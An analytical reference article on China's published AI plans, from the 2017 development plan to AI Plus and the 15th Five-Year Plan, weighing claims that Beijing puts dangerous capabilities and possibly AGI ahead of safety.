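# China's stated AI plans and the concern that they put dangerous capabilities ahead of safety

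## The concern in outline, and how Chinese state plans work

China's government has published its aims for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan). National plans, ministry rules, military guidance and speeches by the country's leader, Xi Jinping, have followed. The largest recent texts are AI Plus, a State Council initiative of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.

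Readers outside China disagree about how to interpret these texts. Many Western analysts see a bid for dominance that puts weapons, surveillance and raw technical power ahead of safety. Others see a programme to spread AI through the economy under tight political control. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School takes the second view in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter. Bequelin argues that China's leaders care most about using AI across the economy and monitoring society, and that talk of an AI "race" obscures both aims. The dispute matters because people who see a bid for dominance often conclude that it is too risky for other countries to slow down.

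### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the concern runs as follows.

1. China's state aims to lead the world in AI. (See "World leadership by 2030: what the development plans promise" and "Whether the Chinese state is aiming at artificial general intelligence".)
2. Its published plans reveal its real intentions. (See the ranking of documents below, and again "World leadership by 2030".)
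3. Those intentions favour capabilities that could cause harm. (See "Military AI in official plans" and "Surveillance, policing and control of information".)
4. Safety comes second. (See "What Chinese policy means by AI safety" and "Safety rules and practice at Chinese AI companies".)
5. Rivals must therefore hurry, at a cost to their own safety work. (See "How competition can lower safety: a formal model", "How fear of China has shaped American decisions, and how Beijing has answered" and "Whether China and the United States would slow down together".)

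The call to hurry is the part of the concern that influences policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a version of it from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow down any more, he says, Chinese projects will pull ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

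One can accept that China wants to lead in AI and still reject the call to hurry, because a country could lead in factory robots or hospital software without threatening anybody's survival. The argument also mixes two fears that call for different remedies. One is that careless Chinese developers will cause a disaster by accident. The other is that they will succeed, and that an authoritarian government will then hold the most powerful technology in history. Stricter safety rules in China would ease the first fear but do almost nothing for the second. Amodei's version of the argument relies on the second, so proof that China takes safety seriously would weaken it less than one might expect.

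### Four kinds of harmful capability

"Capabilities that could cause harm" covers weapons, tools of repression, general capabilities that people can misuse, and systems that people might fail to control. These have different makers and victims, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for another.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a brief by translators of the 2017 Plan, highlights the Plan's passages on AI as a "powerful support" for military command and defence equipment, and on moving technology between civilian and military use. These passages are good evidence that the state wants AI for its armed forces, but they don't show whether Chinese engineers could keep a very capable system under control. They also don't show that the army has what it wants. Elsa Kania, who wrote that part of the brief, cautioned that civilian breakthroughs do not always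 convert easily to military use.

Xinjiang is the clearest case of repression. Authorities in this north-western region have carried out mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Turkic peoples since 2016. Police combined facial recognition, phone tracking and the mass collection of biometric data, and fed the results into an algorithmic system that sorted people for prison, indoctrination or continued surveillance. By some estimates the camps have held up to a tenth of a non-Han population of 11 million. The Ideas Letter's essay places all of this before the current turn to AI. The gravest documented harm on the list therefore did not need a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Whether China will build uncontrollable AI is a separate question, and the surveillance in Xinjiang does not show that it will.

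Misuse is a separate risk because the person who does the harm need not have any link to the Chinese state. A model that is good at writing software can help an attacker break into it, and one that knows enough biology to help design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen. In July 2026 two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the newest leading models. But Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The British institute warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Nobody can recall a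 model once thousands of people have copied it. The lag also offers only temporary protection. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, is about level with the best closed models of half a year earlier. These risks are a reason to worry about Chinese releases, but the releases are weak evidence of what Beijing intends, since companies also release weights to win users.

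Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The example here is a project at the company Z.AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder, told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint (2026). Tang also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach decisions. If self-improving AI is dangerous, it is dangerous even when its developers have no hostile purpose, and a country with no interest in weapons or surveillance could build it.

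### Who writes the plans, and how much they bind

China has a Communist Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party's ranks above the state's. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders under Xi, is at the top of the Party. The Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, approves the Party's major decisions. The Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party.

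On the state side, the State Council runs the government. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission is the planning ministry, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and public AI services. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. All of these bodies publish texts that foreigners quote as "China's plans", but the texts differ greatly in how binding they are.

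| Text | Who issues it | How far it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports and Central Committee decisions | The Party leadership, collectively | Highest authority; lower texts have to conform | The Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan |
| Five-year plans | The State Council drafts, the legislature approves | Set targets for ministries, provinces and officials | The 15th Five-Year Plan |
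| State Council plans and opinions | The State Council, at times jointly with the Party | Direct all levels of government, which fill in the detail | The 2017 Plan; AI Plus |
| Ministry rules, frameworks and standards | Ministries and regulators | From enforceable rules to guidance | The cyberspace regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi and other senior figures | Strong signal; full force comes when collective texts adopt the wording | Xi's call in July 2026 to keep AI under human control |
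| Party journals and newspapers | Party organs | Explain the official line; weight depends on author and column | The state security minister's article on AI of September 2026 |
| Scholars and other state media | Individuals and outlets | No binding force | Expert lectures to legislators |

The ranking follows from how the Party reaches decisions. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains that leaders argue in internal channels and publish what they have agreed. A Party Congress report takes about a year to draft and attracts several thousand proposed revisions. CSIS, a Washington research institute that translates Chinese documents, calls the report "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system.

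Five-year plans pass through a similar chain. For the current one, the Central Committee issued recommendations, and the State Council then wrote a draft with 20 main indicators, which it presented to legislators in its *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period*. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the plan on 12 March 2026. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a law the same day that gives the planning system a legal basis. MERICS, a German institute for the study of China, describes the national plan as an apex plan: every ministry, province and municipality has its own five-year plan beneath it, and the national indicators help set the targets by which superiors judge officials, so an AI goal that becomes an indicator can affect thousands of officials' careers.

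A State Council document is issued with less ceremony, but the notices that CSIS describes still go to governments at every level as policy directives. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, call the system politically centralised yet administratively decentralised. Beijing sets a direction and local officials decide much of what it means, so the results vary from place to place. The type of text also matters. Teaching material from the University of Würzburg distinguishes plans and outlines, which set goals, from directives that state clearly what officials may or may not do.

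Foreign readers can go wrong by treating anything short of a statute as advice. Chinese agencies issue many "regulatory documents" that fall outside the country's law on legislation, and Brookings' *China’s central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* notes that people generally consider them binding anyway.

Xi's speeches carry great weight, but his positions can take years to appear in the Party's collective documents. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, made economic development its top priority. Xi began to argue in 2014 that security deserved equal standing, but the Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the five-year plan that followed still put development first. Wang dates the Party's open endorsement of Xi's position to 2020, so an analyst who read the 2014 speeches as settled policy would have been six years early.

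The authority of an article in the Chinese press depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy, according to a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) takes from the China analyst Alice Miller. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, outranks a piece by one of its "commentators", which outranks an ordinary signed article. The Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* also ranks high. CSIS regards it as a source of early clues to policy, and ministers write in it, including Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Scholars rank well below these sources, even when they are close to power. In a 2018 lecture, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu told members of the legislature that general AI was still in its starting phase and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps (Tan, 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials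 Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Lawmakers heard this view, but the lecture isn't evidence that the state adopted it.

On balance, China's published plans are a fair guide to the general direction it intends to take, but a poor guide to how much any one sentence matters. The Party uses fixed official phrases to instruct its own bureaucracy, so a plan written to fool foreigners would also mislead the officials who have to carry it out. But outsiders cannot read China's classified documents, which presumably contain much of what matters about weapons and intelligence. The public texts also show signs of bargaining. In the brief by Creemers and colleagues, Rogier Creemers compared the 2017 Plan to a wish list for Santa and judged that some passages were there only to "soothe ruffled feathers" among officials. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in the same brief, traced the plan to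 a science ministry that was losing influence and had tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. Yet Creemers also insisted that drafting such a plan uses up real political capital and that considerable money would follow.

### Stated priority, revealed priority and capability

A government's stated priority is what it says comes first, and its revealed priority is the one we can infer from its spending, rules and choices. Capability is what the country can build, regardless of its priorities.

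Mint reports that when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, in 2026, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. This response revealed a priority, and it was prompted by an event that no plan had foreseen. Z.AI announced in August that it had matched Mythos, which is a claim about capability rather than priorities. Qian argues that commentators in the American debate are constantly "mistaking ambitions as achievements", often on the basis of a central policy document.

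80,000 Hours estimates that in December 2026 the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may be as long as nine months. Bloomberg Intelligence, however, found only a 3 per cent difference in scores on one benchmark in October, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026).

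Outsiders can apply four tests to the claim that China's AI plans put safety second to capabilities. They can compare how prominent each aim is in the text, how much money it gets, what deadlines it has, and which aim gives way when the two conflict.

Prominence is the easiest to check and to get wrong. The word for "security" appears 54 times in the 2017 Party Congress report and 91 times in the 2022 report, and many analysts drew conclusions from the rise. Wang rejects counting words this way, and points out that a newspaper of the Party's own training school warned against it in 2012. It is better to check whether a phrase appears in a collectively approved document, where in the document it appears, and whether lower officials repeat it word for word.

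Spending is harder to fake than stated plans, but China's state budget is only part of the picture because private companies build many of the leading models. Those companies' research spending reveals their own priorities. Spending on chips and data centres is also ambiguous, since the same machines can serve a hospital or a missile designer.

Deadlines matter because officials have to answer for them. The 2017 Plan has goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. When a capability goal has a date and a number but the safety goal beside it has neither, that is a sign that officials will pursue the capability goal. Safety is also harder to measure than output, so the difference is not proof of their priorities.

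What the leadership does when development and security conflict is better evidence of its priorities than official language. The formula that the Party adopted in 2020 calls for an "integrated approach to development and security". Later Party writing describes economic development as the "first priority" and national security as the "top priority", which leaves unclear which comes first. The word for security in these texts, *anquan* (安全), also means safety, which makes them harder to interpret for AI. In September 2026, after prominent Americans had called for AI development to slow down, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such calls as "fearmongering", Mint reports. That response suggests that China put speed ahead of caution, but even a government that took the danger seriously might have refused, because China was behind at the time and a general slowdown could have preserved the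 American lead. It would be much clearer evidence if a Chinese regulator held back a profitable domestic model over a safety fault when no foreign rival was involved.

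## World leadership by 2030: what the development plans promise

The belief that China's state aims to lead the world in AI rests mainly on the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan set three deadlines and described how advanced Chinese AI should be, and how large the industry should have grown, by each one. The size targets cover a "core" industry, roughly the firms that sell AI itself, and "related" industries, which are those that AI helps to grow, though the passage with the targets defines neither term.

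| Deadline | Level of Chinese AI | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | above 150 billion yuan | above 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | above 400 billion yuan | above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | above 1 trillion yuan | above 10 trillion yuan |

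A trillion yuan was worth about 149 billion US dollars in December 2026.

Only the targets given in yuan are easy to check. The State Council wanted "some" technologies to lead the world by 2025, but in the same document it claimed that China already led in voice and visual recognition. By its own account, it had met part of the goal eight years early. The 2030 goal is more ambitious and no easier to measure, because the country with the most research papers may not have the best models or the largest companies. Each step also includes a goal for laws and ethical norms, with a deadline but no numerical target.

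### Competition and admitted weakness

The passages that worry foreign readers come before the Plan's targets. In the opening paragraph, the State Council listed building "China's first-mover advantage" as one of the Plan's purposes. A first mover sets the standards, signs up customers and hires the best people before its rivals arrive, and so may keep its lead. A government that believes this has a motive to hurry. The State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition, warned that the major developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology by 2030.

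The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as in high-end chips, key equipment and software. It describes the supply of top researchers as "far from meeting demand". China depended on other countries for much of the science and hardware behind AI. The plan also lists China's strengths: the world's second-largest output of scientific papers and patents, huge amounts of data and a large home market.

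The Plan's translators disagreed about its purpose. In the 2017 brief by Creemers and colleagues, Creemers thought the drafters cared most about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population and transport in the largest cities, and he called it an error to see the Plan merely as a "ploy for world domination". Kania put more weight on rivalry. She thought China might surpass the United States in AI, and she took the Plan's long, detailed research agenda as a sign that its talk of innovation was more than rhetoric.

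### AI Plus and its adoption targets

By August 2025 the emphasis had moved from inventing AI to using it. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council told every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its targets cover smart devices, such as AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and robots, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Their "penetration rate" should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal for which the plan sets no numerical target.

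The State Council's second target is about devices and agents, and it does not specify what the 90 per cent is a percentage of. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, and reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that they gave different answers. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* likewise finds no guidance on how officials should measure penetration. Foreign commentary often describes the target as a promise to put AI into 90 per cent of the economy, and *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) gives a version of this reading.

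How hard it is to reach the target of 70 per cent by 2027 depends on what the percentage measures. If it means the share of new phones and computers with AI features, manufacturers may reach it through their normal upgrades. They shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). If it means the share of organisations that rely on agents in their daily work, the target looks nearly impossible.

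Sheehan doubts the numbers matter much. He describes such plans as "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority technology and officials, companies and universities look for ways to act on it, expecting promotions or subsidies in return. After the 2017 Plan, an economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a middling engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Many such projects waste money, but Sheehan still thinks the 2017 campaign had a real effect, because it brought a surge of start-ups and a much larger research base. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also treats the AI Plus percentages as signals about where to direct effort.

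AI Plus covers the development of AI technology as well as its applications. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* (2026) reports that Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert, told an audience at Davos that the document doesn't mention chips or AGI. He was wrong about chips. The State Council promised support for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips", very large computing clusters and new model architectures. It also wanted Chinese open-source projects to gain influence abroad.

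### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan includes most of AI Plus and is a more authoritative document. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, in his contribution to DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from aisafetychina, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives a count of 30. They probably defined a mention differently. Both found that AI had risen in importance.

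Although AI has a large place in the Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, none of the plan's 20 main indicators mentions it. The closest is the core digital industries' share of national output, which the government aims to raise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. Unlike the targets for carbon emissions and grain, this one is "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the result but does not bind officials to it. The lack of a binding AI target may be why Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

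Most of the civilian AI content concerns inputs. The planners want a national computing network that links data centres and sends work to those with spare capacity. They also want public agencies to buy computing services, smaller companies to pay less for them, and experts to study whether China should build "ultra-large-scale" clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees these measures as a drive for efficiency. Local governments had rushed to build data centres without enough regard for demand or electricity, and scattered sites were competing for scarce chips. She argues that more engineering effort on chips will take time, whereas the state can cut waste in the network now.

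The planners promise better chip manufacturing at both mature and advanced levels, high-performance processors and the software to run them. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes China as pledging "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and quantum technology. In the plan itself, the phrase (also translated as "unconventional measures") applies to technologies in which China wants to stop depending on others: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, under milder wording. The pledge is therefore about self-reliance rather than world leadership in AI, although the measures would also help AI because advanced AI needs advanced chips.

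Charles Sun of Yale describes how the state gets companies to cooperate without ordering them to build particular models. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The model developer Zhipu (now Z.AI) adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finished the plan, because that helped it win public contracts.

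The planners also want AI agents in service industries such as finance and logistics, and robots, including humanoids, in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that agents had become popular only a few months before they appeared in the plan. Beijing can evidently update its priorities quickly, which is a reason not to assume it will follow the 2017 wording exactly.

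### What "leadership" could mean

A country can lead in AI in several ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another. It can have the most capable systems, win the largest share of the world market, or use AI more widely than other countries do, whoever invented it. It can also dominate, using its position to make other countries do what they would otherwise refuse to do.

China is close behind the United States at the frontier. In March 2026 its developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models, according to Caixin, but the best of them trail American models by about half a year, as the previous section described. China's open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Kyle Chan in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The American company Airbnb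 relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Downloads are free, though, so leading in them may bring in little money.

Domestic adoption is harder to compare. About 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China Innovation Watch compares this with a survey in which 54.6 per cent of working-age Americans had used it, and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including children and the elderly, so the real gap is probably smaller.

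American intelligence officials stress dominance, which none of these numbers measures. Defense One (2026) reports that their 2025 threat assessment described China as pursuing a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential country in AI by 2030. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, repeated the claim to Congress in March 2026, according to *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026). In *Opening Statement As Delivered* (2026), she presented it as the intelligence agencies' assessment, not a personal opinion.

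The word "displace" is a fair inference from the 2017 Plan in one sense, because China and the United States cannot both be the "primary" innovation centre. But leading in research does not mean controlling other countries, and the three steps do not mention the United States. The 15th Five-Year Plan sets a softer general goal of "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". In July 2026 Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), but this is weak evidence of modest aims, since any leader whose country is behind has reason to say it.

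### Dominance or diffusion

Sheehan offers the main alternative to the dominance reading. He points out that AI Plus pays relatively little attention to frontier models and concentrates on applying AI roughly as it exists now. Chips, money and skilled people are scarce in China, and AI Plus is the largest public effort to direct them. If the leadership cared mainly about the frontier, sending its own officials elsewhere would seriously hinder that goal. Sheehan concedes that the focus on applications could be cover for a secret programme, a worry that the analyst Julian Gewirtz has raised, but he thinks it more likely that applications are the real priority.

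China also has a domestic motive for its AI plans. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* cites forecasts that the share of Chinese people over 60 will rise from about 22 per cent to 32.5 per cent by 2035, while the number of working-age adults falls. A government facing those changes would want machines to do more of the work even if it had no foreign rivals.

Chan agrees that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He attributes this partly to policy and partly to necessity, because they have less money than American companies and cannot get as many advanced chips. The role of necessity weakens the view that China mainly aims to spread the use of AI. If China emphasises applications because it lacks chips, the emphasis reflects its present limits more than its long-term aims, and could change if it had more chips. The plan to study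 very large computing clusters suggests that Beijing wants to be able to make that change.

Two other contributors to the DigiChina forum see more rivalry in the 15th Five-Year Plan than a reading focused only on diffusion would suggest. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 Plan, finds it more concerned with security than the previous five-year plan. He thinks AI has become the organising idea for transforming industry, with control over critical technologies as a central aim. Chorzempa points to the plan's military metaphors and its talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. He also finds it strikingly similar to the US government's own AI plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and favour speed. Taking such language as proof that China seeks domination would therefore mean concluding the same about the United States.

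Economic adoption and international power are compatible aims. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes diffusion as the plan's focus but also warns that the resulting technologies will give Beijing geopolitical leverage. A country with more productive factories can afford more of everything, including weapons, and a foreign company that builds on Chinese models may find it costly to switch. On the published civilian evidence, the diffusion reading better describes what Beijing has told its officials to do. Beijing does want to come first, as the dominance reading holds, but the targets themselves do not establish that its purpose is control over others.

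### Will China meet the adoption targets?

Singer, also at Carnegie, predicts that China will miss the AI Plus targets. He compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, the 2015 campaign to bring internet services into traditional industries. Internet Plus had plentiful private investment, with an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, and relied on technology that already worked. By 2025, investors had become cautious. Funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade, and indebted local governments could not make up the difference.

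AI is also harder to install than a payment app. Singer argues that a hospital needs months or years of work to fit a chatbot to its procedures and the law before giving it to doctors. Singer concludes that Washington does not need to weaken its safeguards on frontier AI in response to a Chinese strategy document.

Sheehan leans the same way but also gives reasons for the opposite view: the richest cities can still pay for experiments, robot makers work close to the factories that would use their products, and the plan gives ambitious officials political cover to try things. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, is more pessimistic. He finds China weak at spreading technology, as distinct from inventing it, and cites its limited adoption of earlier information technologies and a shortage of skilled people. Sheehan, by contrast, thinks China has spread new technology remarkably well for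 20 years and that the current problem is a lack of money.

The argument about money has weakened somewhat since 2025. Triolo reports a run of stock market listings by Chinese chip and model companies in late 2025 and early 2026, and some banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. More lending does not remove the difficulty of fitting AI into complicated organisations.

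Official figures give little sign that AI adoption is rising quickly. In March 2026 the industry minister said that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In December another official at the same ministry gave the same figure, so either adoption had barely moved or nobody had updated the number. Arcesati suggests a better test than counting installations, namely whether output per worker rises in the industries that adopt AI.

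### Industry targets and results

Judged by industry size, the 2017 Plan looks very successful. Officials put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and above the target for 2030. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that the head of the planning ministry expects related industries to pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same goal as in 2017.

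The 1.2 trillion yuan figure is an estimate by a research institute under the industry ministry. 24 Chasa's *Индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърля 1,2 трлн. юана*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, mentions that the institute is still drafting one standard to define the AI industry and another to decide which firms count as AI companies. Without fixed definitions, the 2025 figure may not measure the same thing as the 2017 target.

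Regional figures add to the doubt. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called that half of the national total, implying about 700 billion yuan nationwide. The institute's estimate of 40 per cent growth in 2025 implies about 860 billion for the same year. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) claims more than 550 billion yuan for Shanghai in 2025. If Beijing kept its half of the institute's 2025 total, only about 50 billion yuan would be left for the rest of the country, including Shenzhen, home of Huawei and Tencent, and Hangzhou, home of Alibaba. The cities and the institute are almost certainly counting different things.

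The total is also a poor measure of technical leadership. Applications made up 55 per cent of it, infrastructure 38 per cent, and models and the software frameworks for building them 7 per cent, or about 84 billion yuan (Tang, 2026, *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%*). Models and frameworks grew fastest, by 189 per cent in a year. Much of the boom came from generative AI, which was not part of the 2017 plan, and Sheehan warns that nobody can fully separate the effect of such policies from growth that was already under way.

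China has made mixed progress on the weaknesses that the State Council admitted in 2017, which are another standard for judging results. Developers around the world now choose to build on Chinese models, so the old complaint about a lack of international influence no longer holds. Chips remain a problem. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, accessed through partners abroad.

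## Whether the Chinese state is aiming at artificial general intelligence

The plans described so far commit China to leading in AI and using it widely, but they do not make clear whether the state is aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Many Americans who want to speed up AI development believe the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so AGI is the possible Chinese aim that matters most to them.

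AGI has become a business buzzword in China, and Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai. Qian suggests that anyone asking how seriously the country takes AGI should first decide what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". The Party leadership and the companies have different aims, and the supply of chips limits what either can do.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

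The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, meaning "general" or "general-purpose", with 人工智能, meaning "artificial intelligence". A translator can render it as "artificial general intelligence", which English readers associate with human-level machines, or as "general-purpose AI", which covers any system that handles many kinds of task, including an ordinary chatbot.

The term appears in passing in the 2017 Plan, where the State Council asked for research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Chinese grammar leaves it unclear whether "general" describes the AI or the mathematical models. In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the official summary of a Politburo meeting stressed the development of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports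 that a *People's Daily* article explained the phrase a couple of months later by contrasting it with "specialized AI", meaning systems built for one task. The article described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages and did not discuss machines that could outthink people.

The industry ministry then made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The term does not appear in the August 2025 AI Plus initiative. It returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, in which the government promises to "explore" paths towards developing the technology.

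Trivium China called the wording in the 2026 five-year plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The same characters had appeared in 2017 and 2023, so this is true only if they meant something else then. aisafetychina makes the narrower claim that the term had not appeared in such a document since the Politburo's mention of it. The 2026 plan is the first five-year plan that directs officials to look for ways to reach general AI. Beijing's city government had used similar wording in May 2023, when it promised to explore "new paths" towards 通用人工智能.

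There is a good argument that the meaning has shifted. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the planners also call for progress on "general-purpose large models", for which they use a separate term, so they probably meant something more ambitious by 通用人工智能. But this doesn't show that they share Silicon Valley's idea of AGI, and aisafetychina still considers both translations possible. The planners also chose a cautious verb, "explore", which Trivium China takes as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route, and perhaps does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

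### What the Party leadership wants

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the most detailed case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It begins with Xi, who urged scientists in 2018 to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the opportunity and "win the advantage". The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with money from the city and support from the science ministry. The city's 2023 measures included shared computing power, open training data and tests of progress towards AGI. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, and Shanghai launched an AGI programme in April 2025.

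Jamestown sees all this as part of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies turn breakthroughs into products. It argues that wide use of AI brings the Party money and legitimacy, and that frontier research gives it technology that foreigners cannot cut off. If so, Beijing's enthusiasm for AI in factories does not show that it is indifferent to AGI.

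That reasoning is sound, but the evidence for an AGI goal is thinner than the title suggests. Jamestown accepts that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 and writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming it, although it quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 Plan. It argues that AI Plus set AGI-linked targets by counting agents and large models as steps towards AGI, but that definition would include every country with a chatbot industry. The local programmes are similarly ambiguous. ChinaTalk notes that their detailed provisions emphasise healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

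Xi's language about mobilising the country is stronger. In January 2026 he urged ministers to take a "whole-of-nation" approach to the bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). In February, at a technology park outside Beijing, he praised the state's ability to choose a goal and concentrate resources on it, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek account of a New York Times article. But in January Xi also warned provinces against reckless spending and told officials to adapt AI to local conditions. His concern about idle data centres suggests that he is not preparing a crash programme.

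Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued the opposite in The Wire China in September 2025. They found no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project, which some Americans want their own government to imitate for AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they wrote, see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They pointed out that the top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. The new five-year plan weakens that last point only slightly, because it attaches no date, number or budget to the exploration.

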